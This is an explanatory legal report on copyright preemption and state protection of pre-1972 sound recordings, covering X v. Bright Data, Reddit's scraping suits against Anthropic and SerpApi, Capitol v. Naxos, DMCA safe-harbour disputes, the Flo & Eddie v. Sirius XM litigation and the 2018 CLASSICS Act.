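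Rub's example was *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, which a federal trial court in northern California decided in 2024. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping (automatically copying) its users' posts and selling the data. The court found that conflict preemption barred those claims. X wanted to make money from the posts, and copyright serves the same interest. Enforcing X's terms would have interfered with users' ability to sell or license their posts. It would also have prevented copying that copyright law permits as fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed uses of a work.

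The extra-element test could miss those harms because X's terms contained a promise, and most courts treat a promise as the extra element that lets a contract claim survive preemption. Conflict preemption would also allow a judge to strike down a website's standard terms without threatening a confidentiality agreement between two companies.

But the approach is less predictable than the majority rule, which Rub himself said is popular partly because it is easy to apply. Many companies have several purposes when they draft terms of service, and they cannot know in advance how a judge will rank them. For example, a website may want to keep its users' deleted posts private and also charge for access to the rest.

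There is also a textual objection, because clause (3) saves state rights that are not equivalent to copyright. If a contract right is not equivalent, a judge who displaces it for obstructing the Act's purposes needs to explain why clause (3) does not protect it. The objection does not rule out preemption, since courts can infer a conflict even where a statute has an express preemption clause. But it suggests that judges should require a specific conflict with federal law, rather than a general sense that the contract restricts too much copying.

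### Reddit's claims over AI training data

In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the AI chatbot Claude, in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. Reddit's five claims were breach of contract, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly obtained at another's expense), trespass to chattels (interference with physical property, here Reddit's servers), interference with its contracts with users, and unfair competition. It did not sue for copyright infringement. That choice matters because fair use is a defence to infringement but not to breach of contract, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*.

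Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that Section 301 displaced the state claims and that the dispute was really about copyright. It argued that Reddit's "mere labels" could not change the substance of the suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. In an order entered on 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court. She agreed with Anthropic that the posts came within the subject matter of copyright, but held that none of the five claims was equivalent to copyright.

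Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) sets out the judge's reasons for each claim. The user agreement restricted how visitors could access the site and prohibited conduct that impaired its technical infrastructure, duties that copyright does not impose. She found an extra element in the unjust enrichment and trespass claims because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. The interference claim concerned Reddit's promises to protect its users' privacy. The unfair competition claim rested partly on Reddit's allegation that Anthropic had publicly claimed to obey robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should not access, while its scrapers ignored the file.

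Thompson's reasoning is more persuasive for trespass to chattels, which requires interference with property, and for claims based on false statements to the public, which are a different wrong from copying. Her reasoning is harder to defend for unjust enrichment under *Altai*'s version of the test, which looks at what state law requires a plaintiff to prove. A plaintiff can ordinarily prove unjust enrichment without showing that anyone bypassed a safeguard, but Thompson relied on what Reddit said Anthropic had done rather than on what the claim required. The House committee's remark about people who break through a database's security gives her approach some support, but the committee was explaining an example that Congress then deleted.

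The order decided only which court would hear the case. A defendant who moves a case to federal court must show that it belongs there, and courts resolve any doubt against the move. Thompson wrote that the two companies "are contractually bound" by the user agreement, but as Rijo notes, such statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". The state court will decide whether there was a contract and whether Anthropic broke it. Anthropic can generally still raise preemption there as a defence, including conflict preemption of the kind that succeeded in the Bright Data case.

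A few months later, Reddit did worse with similar claims in a New York federal court. It had sued SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company, for collecting Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit alleged that they had evaded SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court let most of Reddit's federal claims proceed, under a statute that prohibits breaking technical controls on access to copyrighted works. But it dismissed the state claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted. The court held that these claims were essentially about unauthorised copying, and that evading SearchGuard did not make them different in kind from copyright claims. A claim for civil conspiracy survived because it required an agreement to break the controls.

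The court in California treated bypassing a technical barrier as an extra element, while the court in New York did not. Part of the difference may be procedural, because Thompson had to resolve doubts in favour of state court. The New York court also sits in the Second Circuit, which has long read the extra-element test strictly, and Reddit had a federal remedy there for the evasion itself. For now, whether a website's state claims over AI training data survive may depend on where it sues. Perkins Coie had already advised website operators to review the clauses in their terms that specify the governing law and the court.

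## How did state law govern the older recordings, and did federal limits apply?

Under subsection (c), the states protected pre-1972 recordings through criminal statutes, civil statutes and judge-made law, which differed from state to state on who owned a recording, how long protection lasted and who was exempt. It was also unclear whether the limits Congress had placed on federal copyright, such as fair use, applied to these state rights. State and federal courts in New York disagreed, for example, about whether the federal rules that shield internet hosts from liability for what their users upload applied to these recordings.

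### Differences between the states

Peter Jaszi, a law professor at American University, and his students compared ten states' laws in *Protection for Pre-1972 Sound Recordings under State Law* (2009). The Council on Library and Information Resources (CLIR) published the study with the Library of Congress to help libraries and archives that held old recordings.

Criminal law varied least from state to state. According to a 1979 article cited in the study, 49 states had piracy statutes. All ten states that Jaszi's team examined punished people who knowingly copied a recording without the owner's consent, generally only if they meant to sell the copies or profit from them. Alabama and New Jersey also had provisions that did not clearly require a commercial purpose. All ten exempted broadcasters who copied records for transmission, and four exempted personal use. Only California and Florida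 exempted nonprofit institutions, and only if they had searched for the owner in good faith and found nobody.

Civil law varied much more. North Carolina let owners sue anyone who broke its piracy statute, but another of its laws ended common-law rights in a record once the record was sold for use in the state. The legislature passed that law in response to a 1937 Pennsylvania decision that let a bandleader stop a radio station from playing his records. Even so, a North Carolina appeals court held in 1971 that duplicating a rival's records was unfair competition, although the plaintiff claimed no copyright of any kind. Besek and Keiter (2018), in *Capitol Records v. Vimeo*, describe similar rulings elsewhere. Many states protected records through claims that they did not call copyright.

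States that did recognise common-law copyright disagreed about whether selling a record ended it. Jaszi's team found that a sale counted as publication, and so ended the right, in North Carolina and apparently in Ohio, but not in Florida or New York. They thought California's Civil Code protected a recording only until publication. That is hard to reconcile with the text quoted in Feaster's *Comments on the Desirability and Means of Bringing Pre-1972 Sound Recordings* (2011), which gives the author "exclusive ownership" until 15 February 2047 and does not mention publication.

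Feaster, a historian of early recorded sound, also pointed out that a single state could define ownership in two ways. California's Civil Code gave the right to the recording's author, while the state's piracy statute defined the owner as whoever owned the original master. In the early 1960s, RCA Victor's warehouse in Camden, New Jersey, was demolished, and many early masters went into the Delaware River. Feaster argued that RCA's corporate successor might therefore no longer count as the owner of those recordings under the piracy statutes.

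The length of protection varied too. Colorado limited common-law copyright to 56 years, which Feaster counted from the date of recording. Most states set no term, so their protection would last until 2067, when federal law would end it. Feaster calculated that sound waves traced on soot-blackened paper in 1857 could be protected for 210 years in New York.

### Capitol Records v. Naxos

New York's position came from a dispute over classical music. In the 1930s the Gramophone Company recorded the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, the cellist Pablo Casals and the pianist Edwin Fischer in England. British copyright in recordings then lasted fifty years, so they had all entered the public domain in Britain by 1990. Capitol Records, which had an exclusive licence for the United States, sold remastered versions there. Naxos, a rival label, restored the recordings from copies of the original shellac discs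 and began selling them on compact disc in the United States in 1999 without permission.

Capitol sued in 2002, and a federal trial judge ruled for Naxos, reasoning that Capitol's rights had ended with the British copyrights and that the restored discs were a new product. On appeal, the Second Circuit decided that the case depended on unsettled New York law and referred it to the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. In *Capitol Records, Inc. v Naxos of Am., Inc* (Graffeo, 2005), that court held unanimously that New York common law protected the recordings.

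The main obstacle to a state right was publication. An author who published a book lost common-law copyright in it, and record shops had sold these performances since the 1930s. Graffeo traced the rule for books to a 1774 English case, *Donaldson v. Beckett*, which she read as holding that an author's common-law right would have lasted forever if Parliament had not replaced it with a statutory right of limited length. On this view, publication ended the common-law right in a book only because a copyright statute protected the book from then on. No federal statute did the same for a record sold before 1972, so the sale did not end the state right. She relied on New York cases going back to 1950 and on the Supreme Court's treatment of publication in *Goldstein*.

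Because New York had no term of its own, the recordings had common-law protection until the federal sunset on 15 February 2067.

Graffeo then rejected Naxos's other arguments. The expiry of the British copyrights made no difference, because no treaty or federal statute required New York to apply the shorter British term to these recordings. Capitol had to show only a valid copyright and unauthorised reproduction, not bad faith. It also did not matter how few people still bought the originals, or whether Naxos's restoration amounted to a new product, since Naxos had copied the performances themselves.

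Ochoa's *An Analysis of Title II of Public Law 115-264* criticises the court for relying on a 1997 amendment to the Copyright Act. Under that amendment, selling a record before 1978 did not publish the song on it, but the text did not mention the recording. Ochoa is right about the text, although the older New York cases and *Goldstein* support the result without it. The decision's weakness is that a buyer in London could copy Menuhin's 1932 performance freely, while a New Yorker would have to wait until 135 years after Menuhin made it.

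Fahringer (2018), in *Why the Copyright Act Expressly Preempts State-Level Public Performance Rights*, notes that the court recognised the 1972 cut-off and the 2067 sunset as the only federal limits on the state right. If those were the only limits, fair use, the library exceptions and the safe harbours for internet companies did not apply unless a state adopted its own versions.

### The effect on libraries and archives

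Federal copyright law lets libraries make some preservation copies without permission, and fair use can cover others. Jaszi's team called it "a major unanswered question" whether state common law had any similar exceptions, and *Naxos* did not settle it. Graffeo mentioned fair use only to observe that copying an entire work is generally infringement under federal law, and she saw no reason for a different state rule. This was discouraging for archives, which usually need to copy a whole recording to preserve it.

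In the foreword to the ten-state study, Deanna Marcum of the Library of Congress wrote that the Library was about to put more than 10,000 recordings from before 1925 online, which it could do only because Sony had granted it a free licence. Books and maps of the same age were already in the public domain. She cited a survey that found owners were selling fewer than 4% of historical recordings from before 1925. A library could not buy new copies of the rest or safely publish its own. An archive that put recordings online also had to consider the law of every state where people might listen.

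An earlier CLIR study of a few states found no significant criminal risk in copying recordings for preservation or streaming them free of charge. Civil claims remained a risk even for noncommercial uses, because the two elements of the claim in *Naxos* did not include a commercial purpose.

Some librarians did not want Congress to intervene. Russell, in *ALA's take on pre-1972 sound recordings and copyright law*, explained that the American Library Association (ALA) thought federal copyright would make things worse. No owner had sued a library over preserving these recordings, whereas federal law would expose libraries to statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, even for noncommercial copying. The ALA believed that state courts could already apply fair use, and it asked the Copyright Office to say so. At the Office's public meetings, a representative of the record industry's association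 said that fair use in state law was "on the table" and that the industry would agree not to sue libraries for preservation.

Owners did not sue over the copying, which shows that they tolerated it but not that it was lawful. Feaster tested the point in his comments to the Copyright Office by reproducing sound waves printed between 1874 and 1906, some of which he had played back as sound. He called this "civil disobedience" because he had no permission and could not rely on federal fair use.

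### Safe harbours for internet hosts

Commercial websites had more at stake. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created safe harbours for online services, now in section 512 of the copyright statute. Suppose a user uploads a pirated song to a video site. The site does not owe damages if it did not know of the infringement, removes the file promptly once the owner complains, and meets several other conditions. The owner can still sue the user. The site has no duty to search for infringing files.

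Section 512 shields a host from liability for "infringement of copyright" but does not specify whether that includes copyright under state law. In 2011 a federal trial court held that the shield covers state-law copyright claims, but the U.S. Copyright Office disagreed later that year.

New York's state courts considered whether the DMCA safe harbour covers pre-1972 recordings in a case about Grooveshark, a streaming service run by Escape Media. Willamette Law Online's *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Escape Media Group, Inc* (2013) explains that users uploaded music files to Escape's servers, where others could find and stream them. UMG, Universal Music's recording company, sued in 2010 over its pre-1972 recordings, and Escape invoked the safe harbour. The trial court allowed the defence in 2012 (Inside Tech Media, *N.Y. Court Holds That DMCA Safe Harbor Applies to Pre-1972 Sound Recordings*, 2012).

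The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, reversed in April 2013. Subsection (c) provided that federal copyright law would not annul or limit state rights in the old recordings. The court held that "any material limitation" on those rights would violate the subsection, and that taking away an owner's right to sue for infringement was plainly such a limitation.

Three years later the Second Circuit disagreed in a suit that Capitol and other labels had brought against the video site Vimeo. The suit concerned 199 videos containing the labels' music (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, 2016). The trial judge had followed the Copyright Office and the Grooveshark decision. Leval (2016), in *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC*, reversed on this point. He reasoned that someone liable for infringing a state copyright is liable for "infringement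 of copyright" in the ordinary sense of the words, and that Congress had not added "under this title" to restrict the phrase to federal law. He accepted that this reading made an exception to subsection (c), but called it "tiny".

Leval also relied on the purpose of the safe harbour. Congress wanted companies to invest in internet services without having to check everything their users posted. If the old recordings fell outside section 512, a host would have to search millions of uploads for Beatles or Elvis Presley songs, or risk damages under state law.

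Besek and Keiter agree that Congress probably should have covered the old recordings, but argue that it did not. The Copyright Office's 2011 report, which Besek helped draft, took the same position. Their main textual argument is that section 501 of the Act defines an infringer as someone who violates the rights granted by the Act itself. They add that Congress also left the phrase "under this title" out of fair use and the Act's other limits on copyright. If omitting the phrase extends a limit to state-law rights, then all those limits would apply to the old recordings too, and subsection (c) would have little effect.

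They also object that Leval's reading repeals part of subsection (c) without Congress saying so. Courts infer a repeal only when two provisions cannot both operate, and both provisions could operate here if section 512 covered only federal copyright. Congress had extended the sunset in subsection (c) just one day before it enacted section 512, which makes an implied repeal less likely.

The ruling also would not fully protect hosts. Taken literally, it covers only state claims that count as copyright, so a label could still sue a host for unfair competition in states that protected records that way. Congress used broader language in Section 301(a), which refers to rights "equivalent" to copyright, when it wanted to reach all such claims. Finally, the 1998 Act was a bargain in which copyright owners gained a ban on breaking digital locks. That ban protected only works under federal copyright,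 so on Leval's reading the owners of old recordings were subject to the Act's limits on suing hosts but did not get its main benefit in return.

Besek and Keiter have the better argument on the statutory text, especially about the other limits on copyright. Leval's account of the purpose is more persuasive, but he describes what a sensible Congress would have done in 1998 rather than what Congress did. After 2016, a record label suing a host in New York had good reason to choose a state court, because the Second Circuit's reading of section 512 did not bind state judges. Congress resolved the conflict by statute in 2018.

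### Preserving a claim from federal defences

The dispute centred on subsection (c), which preserved the state right and also provided that federal law would not "limit" it. Many savings clauses provide only that a state claim survives. That leaves room for a federal defence, which can defeat a claim in a particular case without abolishing it. The wording about limits is the best support for the Grooveshark decision, and it also made it hard for libraries to argue that federal fair use protected them.

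But the protection applied only against limits imposed "by this title", meaning Title 17 of the US Code, which contains both the Copyright Act and section 512. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that a different statute, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, barred state intellectual property claims against online services. Section 230 is in Title 47, so the wording of subsection (c) did not restrict it. Besek and Keiter think *CCBill* was wrong too, and note that courts outside the Ninth Circuit have not followed it. While both rulings stood, a host sued over an old recording could claim section 230's broad immunity in a federal court in California and section 512's conditional safe harbour in a federal court in New York, but could not use section 512 in a New York state court.

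Fahringer also asks whether subsection (c) preserved state law only as it stood in 1978 or also as it later developed. He argues that "annulled" can refer only to existing rights, so Congress did not protect new ones, though he concedes that the subsection seems at first to rule out preemption altogether. His reading would be hard to apply to common law, because judges would have to decide whether a ruling like *Naxos* created a new right or recognised an old one.

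## How did the Turtles lawsuits test and narrow state-law rights?

Courts decided the lawsuits over the Turtles' recordings by asking whether a public performance right already existed in state law or would be a new one. In August and September 2013 Flo & Eddie, a company owned by two original members of the band, sued Sirius XM under the laws of California, New York and Florida. Sirius XM, the country's largest satellite radio service, played "Happy Together" and other pre-1972 recordings without paying their owners. State law already prohibited pirating such recordings, and Flo & Eddie argued that it also gave owners the right to control their public performance. Two trial judges agreed in 2014, but by 2021 Flo & Eddie had lost in all three states.

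### Why owners had not sued before

RCA labeled its records of Paul Whiteman's orchestra as not licensed for radio, but a broadcasting company bought some and played them on air. The Second Circuit ruled for the broadcaster in *RCA v. Whiteman* (1940), as Stein (2016) recounts in *Flo & Eddie, Inc. v Sirius XM Radio, Inc*, writing for New York's highest court. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that common-law copyright was only a power to stop others from reproducing a work, and the broadcaster had copied nothing. He added that the right had in any case ended when RCA sold the records, despite the label. In 1955 the Second Circuit accepted that selling a record did not end the right to stop copying, but it did not reconsider Hand's view that playing a record is different from copying it.

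Record companies had a commercial reason to accept *Whiteman*, because radio play advertised their records. Judge Fahey, who agreed with Stein's result, pointed to payola, the practice of paying stations to play a record without telling listeners. Companies would hardly have paid for airplay that hurt their sales. They still lobbied Congress for a performance right, and testified that they had none. In 1995 the president of the Recording Industry Association of America told a House subcommittee that performers "have no rights to authorize or be compensated for" broadcasts.

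Later that year Congress gave owners a limited right to control digital transmissions of their recordings. AM and FM stations remained exempt, as did businesses playing music on their premises. Services like satellite radio received a compulsory licence, so owners could not refuse permission but could collect a royalty, part of which went to the performers. The right covered only recordings under federal copyright. Sirius XM therefore owed a royalty when it played a record from 1973 but not when it played "Happy Together", although it owed the songwriters in both cases.

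This gap mattered more as people stopped buying records. Judge Rivera, who dissented from Stein's opinion, noted that Sirius XM had told federal regulators that streaming services were displacing record sales. About 42,000 of the 280,000 songs in Sirius XM's library dated from before 1972. Rivera inferred that the shift from sales to streaming had prompted owners to invoke rights they had had little reason to use before. That is plausible, though it does not explain why they waited 18 years after Congress created the digital right.

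### The first wins in California and New York

A California statute gave the author of a pre-1972 recording "exclusive ownership" of it, except against someone who made an independent recording, such as another band's imitation. In September 2014 Philip Gutierrez, a federal trial judge in Los Angeles, held that exclusive ownership included public performance. He reasoned that owning a thing ordinarily includes the right to use it and to stop others from using it, and he presumed that a legislature that wrote one exception had intended no others. He did not rule for Flo & Eddie on its separate claim that Sirius XM had unlawfully copied the recordings, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Flo & Eddie Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2014).

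New York had no comparable statute, so the claim there depended on common-law copyright. A federal court hearing a state-law claim must apply that law as the state's highest court would. No New York appeals court had ruled on performance rights in recordings, so the trial judge had to predict how the highest court would rule. In *Flo & Eddie, Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio, Inc.*, McMahon (2014) predicted that it would recognise the right.

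New York courts had long let the owners of plays and films control performances, and McMahon found no case suggesting that recordings received less protection. She also reasoned that Congress would not have needed to withhold a performance right expressly in 1971 unless copyright normally included one. Sirius XM objected that owners had never charged broadcasters. McMahon replied that this showed only that owners had not used the right, and that New York's highest court had recognised the reproduction right in *Naxos* after a similarly long silence.

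Flo & Eddie also had a narrower claim, because Sirius XM could not broadcast a recording without copying it. The company kept old recordings in three main databases with backups, and made another copy on a broadcast server each time it played one. No one disputed that New York law gave owners a right against reproduction. Sirius XM argued that its internal copies were fair use, but McMahon disagreed because the company copied whole recordings for profit so that subscribers could listen to them.

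McMahon acknowledged that her ruling was unprecedented apart from the California ruling, and that it could also expose ordinary radio stations to claims. "The broader policy problems are not for me to consider," she wrote. In Florida, Gayles granted summary judgment to Sirius XM in *Flo & Eddie, Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio, Inc., et al* (2015).

### New York's highest court refuses

A federal appeals court can ask a state's highest court to answer a question of state law instead of predicting the answer itself, a procedure called certification. If the state court agrees to answer, the federal court applies that answer to the case. *Naxos* had reached New York's highest court this way, and in April 2016 the Second Circuit used certification to ask that court whether New York recognised a public performance right in sound recordings.

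The court answered no in December 2016, by four votes to two. Stein cited an 1872 case about a play, in which the court had distinguished the right to copy the script from the right to control performances and had traced the performance right to a statute. She reasoned that common-law copyright in a recording did not have to include every right that copyright can include. She read the later cases, including *Naxos*, as decisions about piracy. She also adopted Hand's premise that someone who lawfully buys a record may play it, because that is its intended purpose.

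Stein also wrote that it would be "illogical" to conclude that a performance right had existed for decades when no court had recognised it and no owner had tried to enforce it in New York. The industry's own testimony to Congress supported her, as did the U.S. Copyright Office's 2011 report, which found that state law did not generally appear to recognise such a right. The Office later clarified that states could still recognise one.

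Her most persuasive argument was that a court could not design the right. Flo & Eddie wanted it to cover commercial uses, but that left unclear whether an AM station would have to pay, or a bar that charged admission on DJ nights. Songwriters could lose income if the owner of a recording kept it off the air. Congress had studied the subject for nearly two decades before 1995, then built a system for licensing recordings, setting royalties and paying performers. New York's judges could not create an equivalent system or order federal officials to set rates for the old recordings. Piracy had raised none of these difficulties, because nobody had a legitimate interest in unauthorised duplication.

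Rivera, joined by Judge Abdus-Salaam, would have recognised a performance right like the one federal law gives newer recordings, with the same exemption for AM and FM radio. She regarded copyright as a bundle of rights that normally includes performance, and saw no logical reason to treat a recording differently from a play or a film. She thought a right could exist even if its scope was uncertain. Like McMahon, she relied on Congress's decision to withhold the performance right in 1971. Stein answered that Congress might equally have thought no such right existed and wanted to make that clear.

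Rivera was right that owners do not lose a right just by leaving it unused. But as Ochoa points out in *A Seismic Ruling Revisited*, she did not say whether state law should also include a compulsory licence. Without one, an owner could have refused to let Sirius XM play a recording, which federal law does not allow for newer recordings. Ochoa had written briefs supporting Sirius XM in these cases, so he was not a neutral observer.

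The case then returned to the Second Circuit, where Flo & Eddie pursued its other claims. Stein had suggested that it might still recover for unfair competition or unauthorised copying. But the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2017), in *Flo & Eddie, Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio, Inc*, held that both claims depended on whether New York recognised a right to control performances. Whether the internal copies were fair use depended on whether the performances they were made for were lawful, and New York had now decided that they were. The court ordered the trial judge to dismiss the whole case.

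### Defeats in Florida and California

The Florida Supreme Court also ruled for Sirius XM in 2017, answering a question the Eleventh Circuit had certified. Like the New York court, it left it to the legislature to create a performance right. Florida legislators had once passed a statute disclaiming such a right and later repealed it, but there was no earlier right for the repeal to restore. Lee (2021), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Flo & Eddie, Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio, Inc.*, quotes the Florida court's finding that no case law in the state had recognised the right when the legislature passed that statute.

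California was Flo & Eddie's best remaining chance because its claim there rested on a statute. The Ninth Circuit certified the question to the California Supreme Court in 2017, in a parallel suit against the internet radio company Pandora. Congress gave owners a federal claim to digital royalties in 2018, and the California court dismissed the case in 2019 without answering the question, so the Ninth Circuit had to interpret the statute on its own.

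Lee reversed Gutierrez's 2014 ruling. He thought the trial judge had been wrong to look up "exclusive" and "ownership" separately in a modern dictionary, because "exclusive ownership" was a legal term that California had used since its first copyright statute in 1872. That statute, copied from a draft code for New York, protected only unpublished works. No state then recognised a performance right in music. The legislature had amended the statute three times without changing the phrase, and California courts presume that a statute does not change the common law unless it does so expressly. Lee concluded that "exclusive ownership" still meant the right to reproduce a work and sell copies.

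This history settles the question less firmly than Lee suggests. The legislators of 1872 had no view about owning recordings, because Edison did not invent the phonograph until 1877. In 1982 the legislature wrote a provision specifically for pre-1972 recordings and removed the old distinction between published and unpublished works. Lee acknowledged that California law had also protected unpublished operas against unauthorised performance, but he explained those cases as protecting the owner's right of first publication. One could instead argue that the legislature, by removing the distinction, meant to extend the same protection to recordings already on sale. Lee answered that such a large change would have needed clearer words, and Flo & Eddie could not cite any case recognising a right over performances of a record after its sale.

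### The argument about national broadcasts

Sirius XM also argued that if New York required permission to play a recording, the state would in effect be regulating commerce in other states, in breach of the dormant Commerce Clause. This defence did not depend on how each state defined copyright. Sirius XM sent the same programmes to the whole country, and its federal licence did not let it vary them by state. It would therefore have had to obtain New York's permission or stop playing the recording everywhere, including in states that required none. North and South Carolina, for example, had statutes expressly rejecting a performance right in recordings.

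In *Goldstein*, Chief Justice Burger pointed out that a state's copyright stops at its borders. That works for tapes, because a seller can stop selling them in California and continue in Nevada. A satellite broadcaster cannot separate its audiences in the same way, a problem the Supreme Court had not faced in *Goldstein*.

Both trial judges who recognised a performance right rejected the dormant Commerce Clause argument against it, but for incompatible reasons. Gutierrez held in a footnote that Congress had authorised states to protect old recordings in Section 301(c), and that Congress can permit state laws the clause would otherwise forbid. McMahon disagreed, because the Supreme Court requires such permission to be "unmistakably clear". She read subsection (c) as protecting state rights from the Copyright Act but not from the Constitution, relying on a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court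 had read a similar savings clause in the Federal Power Act the same way.

McMahon nevertheless ruled against Sirius XM because she did not think New York was regulating commerce when a private owner enforced a property right. She compared common-law copyright to an Indiana law that made people liable for causing a death. The Supreme Court had upheld that law in 1876, even when it applied to ships engaged in interstate trade.

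McMahon's reading of subsection (c) is better than Gutierrez's, since a clause about the effect of one statute is weak evidence that Congress allowed states to burden interstate trade. Her distinction between property and regulation is less convincing, because a court order requiring Sirius XM to pay for each play could change its national programming as much as a licensing statute would. Ochoa reports that Sirius XM had already stopped playing songs by the Turtles and other small owners.

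No appeals court decided the constitutional issue. The New York and Florida cases ended once the states' highest courts had denied the right, and Lee wrote in his final footnote that he did not need to reach the issue. Sirius XM would probably find the argument harder to win today, because in the 2023 pork case the Supreme Court refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid for controlling conduct in other states.

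### What Sirius XM paid

Sirius XM had agreed to most of its payments before any appeals court ruled on the merits. In June 2015 it settled a separate suit by the five major record labels for $210 million, which covered the use of their old recordings through 2017. In November 2016, less than 48 hours before a trial on damages in California, it settled with Flo & Eddie, which by then represented a class of other owners. This second settlement let the parties continue their appeals and made part of the price depend on the results.

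Sirius XM would pay the class $25 million for past plays regardless of the appeals, plus $5 million for each appeal on the performance right that Flo & Eddie won in New York, Florida or California. For the ten years from January 2018, it would also pay a royalty of up to 5.5% of its revenue, adjusted for the class's share of all the recordings it played. That rate would fall by 2 percentage points if Sirius XM won in New York, 1.5 if it won in Florida and 2 if it won in California, so winning all three would reduce the royalty to zero.

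Gradstein, Marzano and colleagues (2016), the lawyers for the class, set out the value of these terms in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion*. Their expert estimated the royalties for two cases, one where Sirius XM's revenue stayed flat and one where it kept growing. The figures below for a 2% royalty are his estimates reduced in proportion to the rate.

| After | Most the class could receive for past plays | Royalty rate | Estimated royalties over ten years |
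|---|---|---|---|
| The settlement, November 2016 | $40 million | 5.5% | $45.5–59.2 million |
| The New York ruling, December 2016 | $35 million | 3.5% | $28.9–37.7 million |
| The Florida ruling, 2017 | $30 million | 2% | $16.5–21.5 million |
| The Ninth Circuit ruling, 2021 | $25 million | 0% | none |

The class's lawyers also compared their deal with the major labels' deal. The major labels accounted for about 80% of the plays of old recordings and received $2.625 million for each percentage point of plays. The class accounted for about 15%, so it would have received $39.4 million at the same rate. It would have matched that figure with a full set of wins, but its guaranteed $25 million was about 63% of it. The major labels got more per play because they settled for a fixed sum while the 2014 rulings still stood.

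When the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2017) approved the settlement in *Flo & Eddie, Inc. v. Sirius XM Radio, Inc.*, it noted that all future royalties would end if Sirius XM won on the Commerce Clause in any of the three federal appeals courts or in the Supreme Court. One such ruling could thus have had the same effect on the royalty as separate wins in all three states. In return for the settlement, class members gave up the right to sue Sirius XM over their old recordings until 2028. Their lawyers could ask for up to a third of the money.

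The two settlements guaranteed a total of $235 million, although no state's highest court ever held that Sirius XM had to pay for playing the recordings. The payments also settled claims over copying, so they do not measure the value of the performance right alone, but they show what uncertainty about state law could cost a national business. The 2014 rulings gave owners bargaining power until New York's highest court answered the certified question two years later.

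### How much state law the courts took away

The cases narrowed state law when measured against the 2014 trial rulings, because owners lost a valuable right in California and New York. But owners lost little compared with what the industry had believed since *Whiteman*, because the courts refused to add a right that no appeals court in the three states had ever recognised. Owners also kept their main protection against piracy. Stein described the right to stop unauthorised copying and sale as settled law, so Flo & Eddie could still have sued someone who sold duplicates of "Happy Together" in New York.

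The courts cut back some claims over copying. McMahon had held that Sirius XM infringed New York copyright by storing recordings in its databases. After the Second Circuit's ruling, a broadcaster that could lawfully play a recording could also defend the internal copies it needed to play it. In California, Lee rejected the misappropriation and conversion claims because Flo & Eddie had based them on the performance right. He also wrote that Sirius XM did not "reproduce" Flo & Eddie's master records. This is hard to reconcile with McMahon's finding that Sirius XM's databases in Washington held 71 Turtles recordings, unless Lee meant only copies made for sale.

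Whether on-demand streaming services had to pay remained unsettled. Fahey joined the majority on the understanding that "public performance" did not include services such as Apple Music, which let a subscriber choose a particular song at any time. He thought such a service in effect rented out the recording and so infringed the owner's existing right to sell copies. The two dissenters would also have required on-demand services to pay, although they classed streaming as performance. Ochoa observes that the six judges would have split three to three in a case against such a service. Rivera believed that Sirius XM's subscribers could request any song, but McMahon had found that they could not choose a particular recording.

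None of these rulings held that federal law had displaced a state performance right. Until Congress replaced Section 301(c) in 2018, states could still create one, and Stein wrote that New York's legislature, not its courts, should decide whether to do so. If a legislature had created one before then, a national broadcaster could have raised the Commerce Clause argument again.

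## How did Congress close the gap in 2018, and what did it leave open?

On 11 October 2018 President Trump signed the Classics Protection and Access Act, which brought almost all uses of pre-1972 recordings under federal law. The Copyright Office had recommended ordinary federal copyright seven years earlier, but Congress created a separate federal right with many of the same features. State law still determines who first owned each recording, and it may still apply to free radio broadcasts.

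### What the Copyright Office recommended

In 2009 Congress instructed the Copyright Office to study whether federal copyright should cover the old recordings. *Pre-1972 Sound Recordings*, the Office's summary of its 2011 report, recommended giving them the same rights and limits as newer recordings. The Office thought Congress's reasons for ending other common-law copyright in 1976 applied equally to the older recordings. Many librarians found the federal exceptions too narrow, but the Office considered them more certain, and generally more generous, than state law.

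The Recording Industry Association of America opposed the change, according to ARSC, an association of sound archivists and collectors that supported it. The record companies mainly objected that a new federal copyright would cast doubt on who owned recordings they already held under state law. The Copyright Office replied that Congress could give the federal copyright to whoever owned the state right just before the new law took effect.

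The Office proposed protecting published recordings for 95 years from publication and unpublished ones for 120 years from the date of recording, with no protection after 15 February 2067. If the ordinary term would end sooner, the owner of a recording published in 1923 or later could have extended it to 2067 by offering the recording to the public at a reasonable price and notifying the Office. The owner would have had to keep the recording available for the whole extension, so recordings that nobody was selling would have entered the public domain earlier.

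### Two rival bills

The CLASSICS Act, which Representatives Darrell Issa and Jerrold Nadler introduced in July 2017, was much narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *The Music Modernization Act* (2018) explains that the bill would have created a federal right over digital public performances of recordings made from 1923 onwards. The right would have lasted until 15 February 2067 regardless of a recording's age. State law would have continued to govern copying and sale. In April 2018 the House unanimously passed the bill as part of the Music Modernization Act, a package that mainly changed how streaming services pay songwriters.

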